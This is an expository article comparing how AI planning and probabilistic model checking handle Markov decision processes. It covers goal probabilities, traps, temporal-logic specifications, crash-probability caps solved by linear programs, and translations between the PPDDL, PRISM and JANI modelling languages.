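# Probabilistic planning and probabilistic model checking compared as tools for safe sequential decisions

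## One decision problem studied by two research communities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that changes step by step, partly by choice and partly by chance. In each state, a decision-maker picks an action, and fixed probabilities determine where that action leads. *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, by Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, retells the example Richard Bellman used to introduce the model in 1957. A factory machine breaks down and produces defective items at random, and its owner has to decide whether to inspect it now or wait until a defective item appears.

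Two branches of computer science later took up the MDP. Researchers in AI planning use it to work out what an agent, such as a robot, should do to reach a goal. Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish whether hardware and software behave correctly, use it to compute how likely a system is to fail or to finish its job. The two groups often compute the same quantity, but *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning* (Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) notes that they developed their methods largely independently. The paper also compares tools from both groups on a common set of models and reports that each group's tools did better overall on that group's own benchmarks.

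### States, actions and policies

Formally, an MDP consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, and a transition function $T$. One of the states is the initial state. The number $T(s,a,t)$ is the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $t$. Some actions may be unavailable in some states. For each available action, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the system reached that state. The basic model also assumes that the probabilities are known and that whoever chooses the actions can see the current state.

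The modeller also defines one or more goal states, which the system should reach, and often some failure states, which it should avoid. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. In verification papers, a policy is usually called a scheduler, a strategy or an adversary. Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, so every event of interest has a definite probability.

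A policy can also depend on the whole history of the run or choose between actions at random. Neither is needed to maximise the probability of reaching a goal in a finite MDP because, as Baier and colleagues note, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises. Other objectives do need memory. For instance, if the goal must be reached within a fixed budget, the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left.

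### A robot with three options

A robot has to get from a starting point to a goal. The model has three states (start, goal and crash), and the robot makes a decision only at the start. Reaching the goal or crashing ends the run.

| Action at the start | Cost | Probability of goal | Probability of crash | Probability of staying at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
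| Long route | 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that takes the short route reaches the goal with probability 0.9, one that takes the long route with probability 0.98, and one that always waits never gets there. Waiting a hundred times and then taking the long route also gives 0.98, at a total cost of 106. No policy does better than 0.98, so this is the start state's maximum goal probability, the highest probability of ever reaching a goal state under any policy. Planning researchers call the task of computing it MaxProb, and Pmax is the model-checking notation for the same quantity. Costs don't affect this probability, so the long route counts as better than the short one even though its cost is five units higher.

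With a few million states nobody can list the policies one by one. The standard method rests on an equation that ties the value of each state to the values of its successors. Write $x_s$ for the maximum goal probability of state $s$, and $A(s)$ for the actions available there. Then

$$
x_s=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if no path leads from } s \text{ to a goal state}\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state}\\[2pt] \displaystyle\max_{a\in A(s)}\ \sum_{t\in S} T(s,a,t)\,x_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
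$$

This is the Bellman equation for the problem. In words, the value of an action is the average of its successors' values, weighted by how likely each successor is, and the value of a state is that of its best action. For the robot, the goal has value 1 and the crash state has value 0, which leaves

$$
x_{\text{start}}=\max\{\,0.9,\ 0.98,\ x_{\text{start}}\,\}.
$$

The third entry comes from waiting, which leads back to the start. Waiting preserves whatever goal probability is assumed for the start, so 0.98 satisfies the equation, but so do 0.99 and 1. The maximum goal probability is the smallest solution, here 0.98. An algorithm that approaches it from above can therefore stop at a larger, wrong solution, and both communities have had to build safeguards against this.

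### Dead ends and traps

The crash state is a dead end, which Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define as a state whose maximum goal probability is 0, meaning that no policy can reach the goal from it. Dead ends and failures can differ. A robot that has locked itself into an empty storeroom is at a dead end but hasn't damaged anything, while a robot that scrapes a wall may have failed by the modeller's criteria but still be able to reach the goal. In the three-state example, the two coincide.

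The start state, by contrast, is a trap, which is a set of one or more states where a policy can stay forever without reaching the goal. The robot can still reach the goal from there, but the policy may never make it leave. The corresponding notion in verification is the end component, a set of states and a selection of their actions such that the actions never lead out of the set and every state in it can be reached from every other by taking them. Traps are the reason the Bellman equation has more than one solution.

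They also complicate the idea of safety. If the robot's designer cares only about avoiding crashes, the best policy is the one with the lowest crash probability. That probability is 0.1 for the short route, 0.02 for the long route and 0 for waiting forever, so the best policy is never to move.

Minimising risk is not always equivalent to maximising the chance of success, though the literature sometimes treats it that way. Kolobov and colleagues remark that one minus the maximum goal probability can be read as the smallest probability of running into a dead end. This is correct when every policy is certain to finish either at the goal or in a dead end, but it fails when a policy can stay in a trap. For the robot, it gives 0.02, while the true minimum is 0. Baier and colleagues give a smaller example, a state with two actions, one that stays put and one that moves to the target. The minimum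 probability of reaching the target is 0, but it becomes 1 if we allow only policies that must eventually take the second action. Similarly, excluding policies that can wait forever raises the robot's minimum crash probability to 0.02 and makes the long route both the safest and the most successful choice. The specification needs some such restriction, because a policy can avoid failure without doing anything useful.

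### Acting towards goals, proving systems correct

Planning began with the problem of getting machines to act. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed STRIPS at the Stanford Research Institute, where the mobile robot Shakey was also built. A STRIPS problem consists of an initial state, a goal, and actions with preconditions and effects, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. If actions can misfire, the right next step depends on what has happened so far, so the planner has to produce a policy instead of a fixed sequence. The International Planning Competition added a part for probabilistic planners in 2004. According to *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), Michael Littman and Håkan Younes co-organised this part mainly to introduce a common input language and establish some first benchmarks.

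Planning theory long relied on the convenient assumption that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Kolobov and colleagues point out that this excludes many problems, since a rover on Mars or a robot in a building with staircases can be lost for good. The three-state robot also violates the assumption, because even its best policy crashes one time in fifty.

Model checking grew out of efforts to prove systems correct. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Joseph Sifakis, found ways for a computer to go through the states of a system model and decide whether the model satisfies a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Work on probabilistic versions started in the same decade. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces this work to randomised algorithms, in which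 processes toss coins to break ties, and whose correctness was hard to establish when many processes ran at once. Applications then spread to communication protocols, security and safety-critical systems. More recently the field has moved towards synthesising policies from a formal specification, especially for robots, which has brought it closer to planning.

Because of these histories, the two communities make different assumptions about who makes the choices in an MDP. In a planning problem the agent makes them, so planners look for the best policy. In a model of a distributed algorithm the choices usually represent the order in which the processes run, and in a security model they represent an attacker's moves. The designer controls neither, so the analysis has to consider the worst policy. For example, the claim that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.05 can be made true if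 the designer's controller picks the route, because the long route has a risk of 0.02. If the designer doesn't control the choice, the claim is false, because the short route has a risk of 0.1. The two computations use the same model and differ only in whether they minimise or maximise the crash probability.

### A policy, a number and a verdict

The tools' outputs differ accordingly. A probabilistic model checker classically returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the probability of some property lies above or below a threshold. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) adds that such tools can also compute the probability itself, up to some precision, and can produce the optimal policy as diagnostic information, though this may take considerable extra work. A planner's main product is the policy. The planner described in *mGPT* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011)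 computes values for the states it needs and a policy that takes the best-looking action according to those values. At the 2004 competition, it sent actions to a server one at a time and received the outcome of each, for 30 runs on each problem.

The two communities differ in emphasis. A model checker reports the robot's maximum goal probability, 0.98, and can also identify the long route as the one that attains it. A planner built for MaxProb returns the long route and computes the 0.98 while finding it. This difference affects tool design. A policy for execution needs to cover only the states the agent can reach by following it. A model checker has to support a wide range of temporal properties, and Klauck and colleagues argue that this limits which algorithms it can use.

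Five tools recur in comparisons of the two fields. The first three are model checkers and the other two are planners.

- PRISM is one of the oldest and best-known probabilistic model checkers, and it has its own modelling language and a large collection of case studies.
- Storm is a more recent model checker with a strong record for speed, which users can also run from Python programs.
- The Modest Toolset is a collection of tools for systems with random, timed and continuous behaviour; its component mcsta handles MDPs.
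- mGPT is Bonet and Geffner's planner from the 2004 competition. It originally minimised expected cost, and Felipe Trevizan and colleagues later extended it to goal probabilities.
- Probabilistic Fast Downward adds chance to Fast Downward, a widely used planner for problems without it.

### State explosion

All five face the same obstacle, which is that a small description of an MDP can produce an enormous number of states. Modellers describe a realistic MDP through variables and rules rather than state by state, and the tool derives the states from that description. Bonet and Geffner note that in planning models, the number of basic facts that can be true or false grows polynomially with the size of the input, while the number of states is in general exponential in the number of facts.

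Suppose the robot moves among 100 positions in a building with 20 doors, each open or closed. The description uses 120 facts, one for each position and one for each door. The number of states is $100 \times 2^{20}$, or about 105 million, and each additional door doubles it. Researchers call this growth state explosion, and it occurs even in small games. Volk and colleagues model a children's game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, the MDP has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds of fruit and four pieces of each, has around 22,500.

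The size of model a tool can solve depends heavily on how the tool stores it. Baier and colleagues ran Storm on a standard set of MDP case studies with a limit of 10,000 seconds. When Storm stored states and transitions individually, the largest model it solved had about 130 million states, so adding one door to the robot's building would make that model too large to solve this way. A mixed method, which keeps part of the data in compressed form, solved a model with 2 billion states in 26 minutes. Earlier work with full compression had solved certain very regular systems with up to $10^{30}$ states in seconds.

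Compression of this sort has been the main response in model checking, where the analysis often must cover the entire state space. Planners more often try to avoid generating most of the states, using hints from the compact description about which ones could matter for reaching the goal. The potential savings are large, and some verification researchers have also tried the idea. Baier and colleagues cite a learning-based method that visited fewer than 2,000 of the $10^{13}$ states of a mutual exclusion protocol (a protocol that keeps two processes from using the same resource at once) and still determined the probability in question to within one part in a million.

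## How goals and safety limits are specified

A specification must state what the system should achieve, what it should avoid, and how far the designer will compromise one for the other. If it only forbids crashes, a robot can satisfy it by never moving. Verification researchers usually write these requirements as logical formulas with probability thresholds, while planning researchers usually assign costs to actions and look for the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

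### Requirements as temporal formulas

Model checkers take requirements written in temporal logic. Its formulas are true or false of a run, the sequence of states the system passes through. Let $a$ and $b$ be conditions on single states, such as "the robot is at the goal". Then $F\,a$ is true of a run if $a$ holds at some point, $G\,a$ if $a$ holds at every point, and $a\;U\;b$ if $b$ holds at some point and $a$ holds at every point before it. A probability operator turns a statement about runs into one about the system. For instance, $P_{\ge 0.95}[F\,\text{goal}]$ means that the system reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95.

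In an MDP this probability depends on the policy, so the same formula can be used for two tasks. Verification checks whether the formula holds under every policy. Synthesis looks for a policy that makes it hold and returns either that policy or evidence that none exists. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes synthesis as possibly the more ambitious task. The three-state robot fails verification because it may wait forever, but synthesis succeeds by finding a policy that takes the long route.

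The requirement "reach the goal" is written $F\,\text{goal}$, and "reach the goal while avoiding failure" is written $\neg\text{crash}\;U\;\text{goal}$. The two differ only when a failure doesn't end the run, for example when a robot scrapes a wall and carries on to the goal. To handle the until formula, a tool can use the Bellman equation for the maximum goal probability but give every failure state the value 0, even if a path leads from it to the goal.

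"Always return to base" is written $G\,F\,\text{base}$. It means that at every point in the run, the robot is at the base or will be later, so it visits the base infinitely often. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) doesn't allow this formula because $F$ is directly inside $G$, and PCTL permits only one temporal operator inside each probability operator. Linear temporal logic (LTL) lets temporal operators combine freely. PRISM accepts both kinds of formula.

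PRISM also accepts limits on expected values. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate how these differ from limits on probability with a robot on a grid of six cells, one of them hazardous. One requirement is that the robot must have a probability of at least 0.9 of never entering the hazardous cell. Another is that it must enter that cell at most 4.5 times on average in its first $k$ steps. A robot could meet the second requirement and still enter the hazardous cell on every run.

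### How a formula enlarges the MDP

A policy can maximise the probability of $F\,\text{goal}$ without memory, but it needs memory for many other LTL formulas. Suppose the robot has to visit rooms A and B in either order, written $F\,A \wedge F\,B$. When it is in the corridor, its best action depends on which rooms it has already visited as well as on its position. Model checkers add this memory to the MDP in five steps.

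1. The tool translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run one state at a time. The automaton may have several possible moves for the same input, and it accepts a run if some sequence of moves passes through an accepting state infinitely often.
2. The tool converts this machine into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has exactly one move for each input and a more complicated rule for accepting runs.
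3. The tool forms the product, an MDP whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an MDP state and an automaton state. If an action leads from $s$ to $t$ with probability $T(s,a,t)$, then in the product it leads from $(s,q)$ to $(t,q')$ with the same probability, where $q'$ is the automaton's next state after reading $t$.
4. The tool looks for end components of the product in which a policy can stay forever and satisfy the formula.
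5. The tool computes the maximum probability of reaching one of these end components, which is an ordinary MaxProb problem.

For $F\,A \wedge F\,B$ the automaton needs four states, one for each set of rooms visited so far. The resulting policy chooses an action for each pair $(s,q)$. In the original MDP this is a finite-memory policy, where $q$ records which of the two rooms the robot has visited.

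End components act as traps when the aim is to reach a goal, but a policy for a recurring task has to end up in one. Any end component that contains the base suffices for $G\,F\,\text{base}$, because a policy can keep visiting all the component's states and so return to the base infinitely often with probability 1.

The automaton has to be deterministic because a nondeterministic one can commit to a transition that leads to acceptance for only some later random outcomes. For example, a formula may be true whether a door turns out to be open or closed, while the automaton has to move to a state that accepts only one of these outcomes before the outcome is known. If each outcome has probability 0.5, either move leads to acceptance half the time. The product would then give the formula a probability of 0.5, although it is certain to hold.

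The size can grow exponentially at both of the first two steps. A formula for visiting $n$ rooms in any order needs an automaton that distinguishes $2^n$ sets of visited rooms. Ten rooms require 1,024 automaton states, and the product with a building of 100 positions and 20 doors can have about 107 billion states. Making the automaton deterministic can add a second exponential, so the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though only polynomial in the size of the MDP. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that better methods reduce this to a single exponential for systems without choices. For MDPs, no such improvement is possible in general. Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2018), in *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints*, cite a 1995 proof that policy synthesis for LTL is complete for double-exponential time, so the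 hardest instances need that much time.

Planning researchers also needed memory when they wanted to reward behaviour over time. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a care robot rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Their method also enlarges the MDP, but during the search. After each step, it rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be satisfied, a technique called progression. For example, once the robot has visited room A, $F\,A \wedge F\,B$ becomes $F\,B$. The planner creates an enlarged state only when the search reaches it, so it does no work for histories it never considers. The resulting MDP isn't always the smallest possible, but finding the smallest one could require exploring states the search would otherwise skip.

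### Costs, penalties and priorities

The standard planning objective is the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP). Each action $a$ has a positive cost $C(a)$, and the aim is to reach a goal at least expected total cost. Goal states have value 0, and every other state satisfies

$$
V(s)=\min_{a\in A(s)}\Big[\,C(a)+\sum_{t\in S}T(s,a,t)\,V(t)\Big].
$$

This objective already excludes the robot that never moves. Each wait costs 1, so waiting forever costs infinitely much.

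Crashes are harder to fit in. If a crash simply ends the run at no further charge, the short route costs 1 and the long route 6, and the planner treats crashing as no worse than arriving. If a crash costs infinitely much, every route has infinite expected cost and the planner can't tell them apart. A common compromise is to charge a finite penalty $D$ for ending in a dead end. The expected costs are then

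$$
\text{short: } 1+0.1D,\qquad \text{long: } 6+0.02D.
$$

The long route costs 5 more than the short one but lowers the crash probability by 0.08, so it has the lower expected cost when $D$ exceeds $5/0.08=62.5$. At $D=50$ the planner picks the short route (expected cost 6 versus 7), and at $D=100$ it picks the long one (8 versus 11).

The penalty is easy to add to an existing planner, but it controls risk only indirectly. The designer has to express how bad a crash is in units of travel cost, and the acceptable value depends on the model. If the long route cost 16 instead of 6, the switching point would move from 62.5 to 187.5, and a penalty of 100 would select the riskier route instead of the safer one, even though the specification had not changed.

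MaxProb avoids this problem because it ignores cost, but for the same reason a MaxProb planner may return a policy that waits a hundred times before it takes the long route. The usual remedy is to find the policies with maximum goal probability, then choose the one with the lowest cost. For the robot, that policy takes the long route immediately. Kolobov and colleagues model these priorities as an infinite penalty on dead ends. Verification researchers have used similar orderings for robots. Baier and colleagues describe work in which the tool first maximises the probability of finishing a task, then maximises the progress made if the robot can't finish, and then minimises expected time or cost.

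Strict priorities can force a planner to accept a large increase in cost for a tiny gain in the probability of success. If a third route reached the goal with probability 0.9801 at a cost of 10,000, the planner would have to take it to gain one extra success in ten thousand runs.

### Capping the probability of failure

A constrained SSP lets a designer limit the probability of a crash to, say, 0.05. Each action has a main cost and one or more secondary costs, and the planner minimises the expected main cost while keeping each expected secondary cost within a limit. To limit crashes, the designer treats a crash as another way for the run to end and assigns it a secondary cost of 1. The expected secondary cost then equals the crash probability.

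If the robot must always choose the same route, only the long one meets the cap, at a cost of 6. But suppose it can choose at random, taking the short route with probability $p$ and the long one otherwise. Its crash probability is then $0.1p+0.02(1-p)$, which stays within 0.05 as long as $p\le 0.375$. Its expected cost is $p+6(1-p)=6-5p$, which falls as $p$ rises. The permitted policy with the lowest expected cost therefore takes the short route with probability 0.375, at an expected cost of 4.125.

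A linear program finds this policy without anyone having to guess its form. The variable $x_{s,a}$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$; researchers call these numbers occupation measures. They behave like a flow. One unit enters at the initial state, and in every state where the run continues, the flow out equals the flow in:

$$
\sum_{a\in A(s)}x_{s,a}-\sum_{s'\in S}\sum_{a\in A(s')}T(s',a,s)\,x_{s',a}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s \text{ is the initial state}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
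$$

For the robot, waiting adds equally to the flow out of the start and the flow into it, so it cancels from the equation. The program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & x_{\text{short}}+6x_{\text{long}}+x_{\text{wait}}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{\text{short}}+x_{\text{long}}=1,\\
& 0.1x_{\text{short}}+0.02x_{\text{long}}\le 0.05,\\
& x_{\text{short}},\,x_{\text{long}},\,x_{\text{wait}}\ge 0,
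\end{aligned}
$$

and its solution is $x_{\text{short}}=0.375$, $x_{\text{long}}=0.625$ and $x_{\text{wait}}=0$. To obtain the policy, the planner divides each action's count by the total for its state.

The linear program also shows why the optimal policy randomises. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the region of permitted solutions. Without the cap, the corners correspond to policies that never randomise, here "always short" and "always long". The cap cuts the line between those two points, removing "always short" and creating a new corner at 0.375, where the cost is lowest. More generally, each cap adds at most one action to the number an optimal policy needs, so with one cap, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

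The penalty of 62.5 is the slope of that line, so each reduction of 0.01 in crash probability adds 0.625 to the cost before the penalty. At $D=62.5$ the short route, the long route and every mixture of them have the same penalised cost, 7.25. At any other penalty the planner picks either the short route or the long route, so no other penalty leads to a crash probability of 0.05. A designer who doesn't want to fix the penalty or the crash probability in advance can ask for the whole trade-off, which the planner returns as a set of policies that no other policy beats on every objective at once. *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, by Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, extends heuristic search to this task.

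The limit on crash probability holds before the robot randomly chooses a route. Once it has chosen the short route, its crash probability is 0.1, twice the limit. An operator who counts crashes over many missions may accept this, but a passenger on the short route may not. If the limit must also hold after the choice, the robot must take the long route, which has a cost of 6.

A cap can also be impossible to meet. If the robot has to set off and its crash probability may not exceed 0.01, neither route nor any mixture of the two meets the cap, so the linear program has no solution. With a penalty instead of a cap, the planner always returns a policy, even if its risk is unacceptable. Real rules can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car in Singapore that comes up behind a vehicle parked next to a solid double white line. One official handbook has a rule to leave a one-metre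 gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another has a rule against crossing the line. If the lane is too narrow, the car can't obey both.

### Minimising cost under temporal formulas

Caps on single failure states don't cover a requirement such as "visit the three rooms, and never enter the same room twice". Verification researchers extended the linear program to handle such requirements and called this multi-objective model checking. Etessami and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), look for a policy that satisfies each of several LTL formulas with at least the probability required for that formula. Forejt and colleagues cover related methods in a 2011 survey, *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. The general method is to build a deterministic automaton for each formula, take the product of all the automata with the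 MDP, and solve a linear program over that product.

Many designers instead optimised a policy, checked it against the formulas and, if it failed, altered the model and started again. In *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Teichteil-Königsbuch objected that there was no easy way to know which alteration would make a failed formula true. He proposed to maximise reward and enforce PCTL constraints in a single optimisation. This was difficult because his rewards were discounted (a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ times its value, for some $\gamma<1$), while the probabilities in the formulas were not. His algorithm solves a linear program in which both are discounted, then computes the undiscounted probabilities for the resulting policy. If a constraint fails, it moves $\gamma$ closer to 1, for example from 0.9 to 0.99, and solves the program again.

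His grid experiments show why tuning rewards by hand is awkward. The agent could earn a reward in the bottom right corner and had to reach the top right corner with probability at least 0.8, while a penalty area lay in the middle. At first it collected the reward and went up the right-hand side. Limiting the probability of entering a square on that side to 0.3 made it turn back and go round the penalty area the other way. Also limiting the probability of entering a region at the top left to 0.7 sent it to the right again. The method scaled poorly. With three constraints, a grid of 2,500 cells took 19 seconds and one of 5,625 cells took 12 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the linear programs.

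Some combinations of reward and constraint have no best policy. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every step it spends in a room but must eventually leave. Staying one step longer is always better, but staying forever breaks the rule. Sprauel, Kolobov and Teichteil-Königsbuch (2014), in *Saturated Path-Constrained MDP*, studied constraints that must hold with certainty, such as "the system must end up in $s$", and proved that randomised policies can still come as close to the best possible value as the designer likes. The robot, for example, could leave with a very small probability at each step. The paper also reports that its algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than the next-best alternative.

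Baumgartner and colleagues address the size of the product itself. They consider SSPs in which some policy reaches the goal with certainty, and look for the lowest-cost such policy that also satisfies a list of LTL formulas with given probabilities. Because every run ends at a goal, they evaluate each formula as if the last state repeated forever. This narrows what some formulas can express. For example, $G\,F\,\text{base}$ now means only that the run ends at the base. It also lets the planner track the formulas as it searches, either by progression or by following all possible moves of the nondeterministic automaton at once. The planner builds on i-dual, an earlier algorithm that solves linear programs on growing parts of the state space. A heuristic computed from each automaton gives an upper bound on the probability of satisfying the formula, which lets the planner discard hopeless regions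 early.

They compared several versions of this planner with PRISM's multi-objective engine on two sets of problems, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. In the factory problems, up to eight machines had to pass a part down an assembly line in a prescribed order, and some machines failed 20% of the time. In the other set, two robots, Wall-e and Eve, moved through a corridor with four to seven rooms under five constraints. For example, the robots had to meet each other with probability at least 0.5, and Wall-e had to avoid visiting any room twice, except possibly the last, with probability at least 0.8.

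The planner outperformed PRISM on both sets. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to PRISM's deterministic automata, which can be much larger than nondeterministic ones. For one factory formula, the nondeterministic automaton had 13 states and the deterministic one 29,979. For the rule against repeated visits with five rooms, the nondeterministic automaton had 48 states and the deterministic one 2,857. The planner's heuristic, however, added variables to its linear program. With six rooms, the same rule produced an automaton of 112 states, and the heuristic for it accounted for about 40% of the variables in the final program. The best version overall used the heuristic only for automata with fewer than 100 states.

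This is good evidence that avoiding the full product can help when the formulas are complicated. It is weaker evidence about the two kinds of tool in general, since the planner's developers ran the comparison themselves, on just two problem families and against only one model checker. The paper also included a proof that progression avoids the second exponential, but Baumgartner and colleagues later published a correction saying that the proof is wrong and that a correct algorithm has higher complexity. They had used a correct version in the experiments, so the measurements are still valid. A follow-up paper, *Progression Heuristics for Planning with Probabilistic LTL Constraints* (Mallett, Thiebaux and Trevizan, 2021), added heuristics for progression and reported an even larger lead over verification methods.

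*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for limits that must hold with certainty, limits on the probability of overspending a budget and limits on expected cost, as well as versions that apply throughout the run. The algorithm finds a policy whose value is at least as good as the constrained optimum, but the policy may exceed the limits by a small amount $\epsilon$. A designer who can't accept any excess could lower the limits by $\epsilon$ beforehand, at some loss of value. McMahan also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better guarantee unless P = NP.

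Multi-objective methods have also made it easier to specify conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the robot reaches the goal given that its battery warning comes on. The policy influences both events, so a tool can't maximise the two probabilities separately and divide one by the other. An older method sends every run that can no longer meet the condition back to the start, which creates loops that slow value iteration. In *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use a weighted sum instead. To test whether the maximum conditional probability reaches a threshold $\lambda$, they give a run a score of $1-\lambda$ if it meets the condition and reaches the goal, $-\lambda$ if it meets the condition but misses the goal, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is at least $\lambda$ if some policy that can meet the condition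 has an expected score of at least 0. They repeat the test with different values of $\lambda$ to narrow down the maximum, and on some benchmarks this was several orders of magnitude faster than the older method.

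## Modelling languages and the translations between them

The planners in the 2020 comparison accept only PPDDL, while the model checkers accept PRISM's language, JANI or both. Klauck and colleagues therefore had to translate every benchmark before all the tools could run on it. The translations preserve the maximum goal probability, but they can make a model much larger, which can disadvantage the tools that receive the translated version.

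### One model in two languages

Suppose a robot starts in the first of three rooms in a row and has to reach the last. Each move to the next room succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a crash, so the robot reaches the last room with probability $0.9^2=0.81$.

Younes and Littman introduced PPDDL, the probabilistic planning domain definition language, as the common input language at the 2004 competition. A PPDDL model consists of a domain and a problem. The domain defines predicates and actions, which can both have parameters (written with a question mark). The problem lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

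```
(define (domain building)
  (:types room)
  (:predicates (at ?r - room) (next ?r ?s - room) (crashed))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?r ?s - room)
    :precondition (and (at ?r) (next ?r ?s) (not (crashed)))
    :effect (probabilistic
      0.9 (and (not (at ?r)) (at ?s))
      0.1 (crashed))))

(define (problem three-rooms)
  (:domain building)
  (:objects r0 r1 r2 - room)
  (:init (at r0) (next r0 r1) (next r1 r2))
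  (:goal (at r2)))
```

Filling in a predicate's parameters with objects gives a fact, such as `(at r0)`. A state is the set of facts that are currently true, and an action adds or removes facts.

A PRISM model consists of modules, which contain variables and guarded commands:

```
mdp
module robot
  pos : [0..2] init 0;
  crashed : bool init false;
  [move] pos<2 & !crashed ->
         0.9:(pos'=pos+1) + 0.1:(crashed'=true);
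endmodule
```

The condition before the arrow is the guard, which must be true for the robot to take the command. The possible outcomes follow the arrow, and a prime marks a variable's new value. The modeller states the property separately, here as `Pmax=? [ F pos=2 ]`.

The label `[move]` matters once there is a second module. If both modules have commands labelled `move`, they must take them in the same step, which is called handshake synchronisation. PRISM also lets the modeller copy a module and rename its variables. *Improving Probabilistic Bisimulation for MDPs Using Machine Learning* (2023) includes a PRISM model of a coin protocol whose second process is such a copy. If a copy of the robot keeps the label `move`, the two robots always move together, and a crash by either one stops both. Giving the copy its own label lets them move independently.

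JANI expresses the same ideas as a network of automata. The robot's automaton would have two locations, "running" and "crashed", and one edge with the guard `pos<2`. The edge leads back to "running" and adds 1 to `pos` with probability 0.9, and leads to "crashed" with probability 0.1. JANI files use JSON, a general data format that programs can parse easily but takes far more text than PRISM's notation. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) calls PRISM's language a de facto standard for probabilistic modelling and describes JANI as a format for exchanging models between tools.

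### Why the comparison left out RDDL

In PPDDL, facts change only through the effects of actions. This is awkward for traffic control, where cars keep arriving at every junction whatever the lights do. The modeller would have to add all those arrivals to the effects of every action.

Scott Sanner introduced the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language (RDDL) in 2010 to handle such problems. An RDDL model gives each state variable its own rule for its next value, which can depend on the current state and on all the actions in that step. For example, the number of cars at a junction can depend on random arrivals and on several lights at once. Together, these rules form a dynamic Bayesian network. Sanner's *RDDL Tutorial* uses traffic control to show why PPDDL needed unrestricted concurrency and a way to resolve conflicting effects. RDDL can also describe problems in which the agent sees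 only part of the state, as *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) notes. pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description* includes real-valued variables and constraints on states.

Klauck and colleagues left RDDL out because they knew of no RDDL benchmarks that require computing a goal probability and no RDDL planner that computes one. Their planning results therefore cover only PPDDL planners, although RDDL was the newer competition language.

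### From JANI to PPDDL

*Compiling Probabilistic Model Checking into Probabilistic Planning* (Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2018) presented the first translation from JANI to PPDDL. The main difficulty is arithmetic, because the optimal PPDDL planners can't handle numeric variables and the translation has to express numbers as objects and facts.

For the three-room robot, the values of `pos` become the objects `n0`, `n1` and `n2`, and the fact `(value pos n0)` records that `pos` is 0. Addition becomes a table of facts in the initial state, such as `(sum n0 n1 n1)` for $0+1=1$, and comparison becomes a second table, with facts such as `(less n0 n2)`. The tables need six sums and three comparisons for integers from 0 to 2, and 5,151 sums and 5,050 comparisons for integers from 0 to 100.

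Each edge becomes an action whose parameters hold the numbers involved:

```
(:action robot_move
  :parameters (?i ?j - int)
  :precondition (and (at_robot running) (value pos ?i)
                     (less ?i n2) (sum ?i n1 ?j))
  :effect (probabilistic
    0.9 (and (not (value pos ?i)) (value pos ?j))
    0.1 (and (not (at_robot running)) (at_robot crashed))))
```

Here `?i` is the current value of `pos`, and the sum table forces `?j` to be one higher.

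The translation turns the property into an extra action. Its precondition is the condition the robot should reach, `(value pos n2)`, and its only effect is to make a new fact, `(property_satisfied)`, true. That fact is the planner's goal. Klauck and colleagues write that this would also work for minimum probabilities if the planner could compute them. But it wouldn't always work, because a minimising policy could keep taking other actions and never take the extra one.

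If a guard contains "or", the translation creates one action for each alternative, because Probabilistic Fast Downward doesn't accept such preconditions. The number of actions can grow quickly, since a guard that requires at least one condition from each of ten pairs has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ alternatives. In one family of mutual exclusion benchmarks, the number of actions grew exponentially for this reason, and the resulting MDPs had many redundant transitions.

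The translation accepts a JANI model only under four restrictions:

- The model must have a single initial state. JANI describes initial states with a formula, which may allow exponentially many of them. For example, if it leaves 20 doors unspecified, there are about a million initial states. A PPDDL problem can list only one.
- Every integer variable must have a lower and an upper bound, because the arithmetic tables have to be finite. Clocks and continuous variables aren't allowed, since the planners don't support them.
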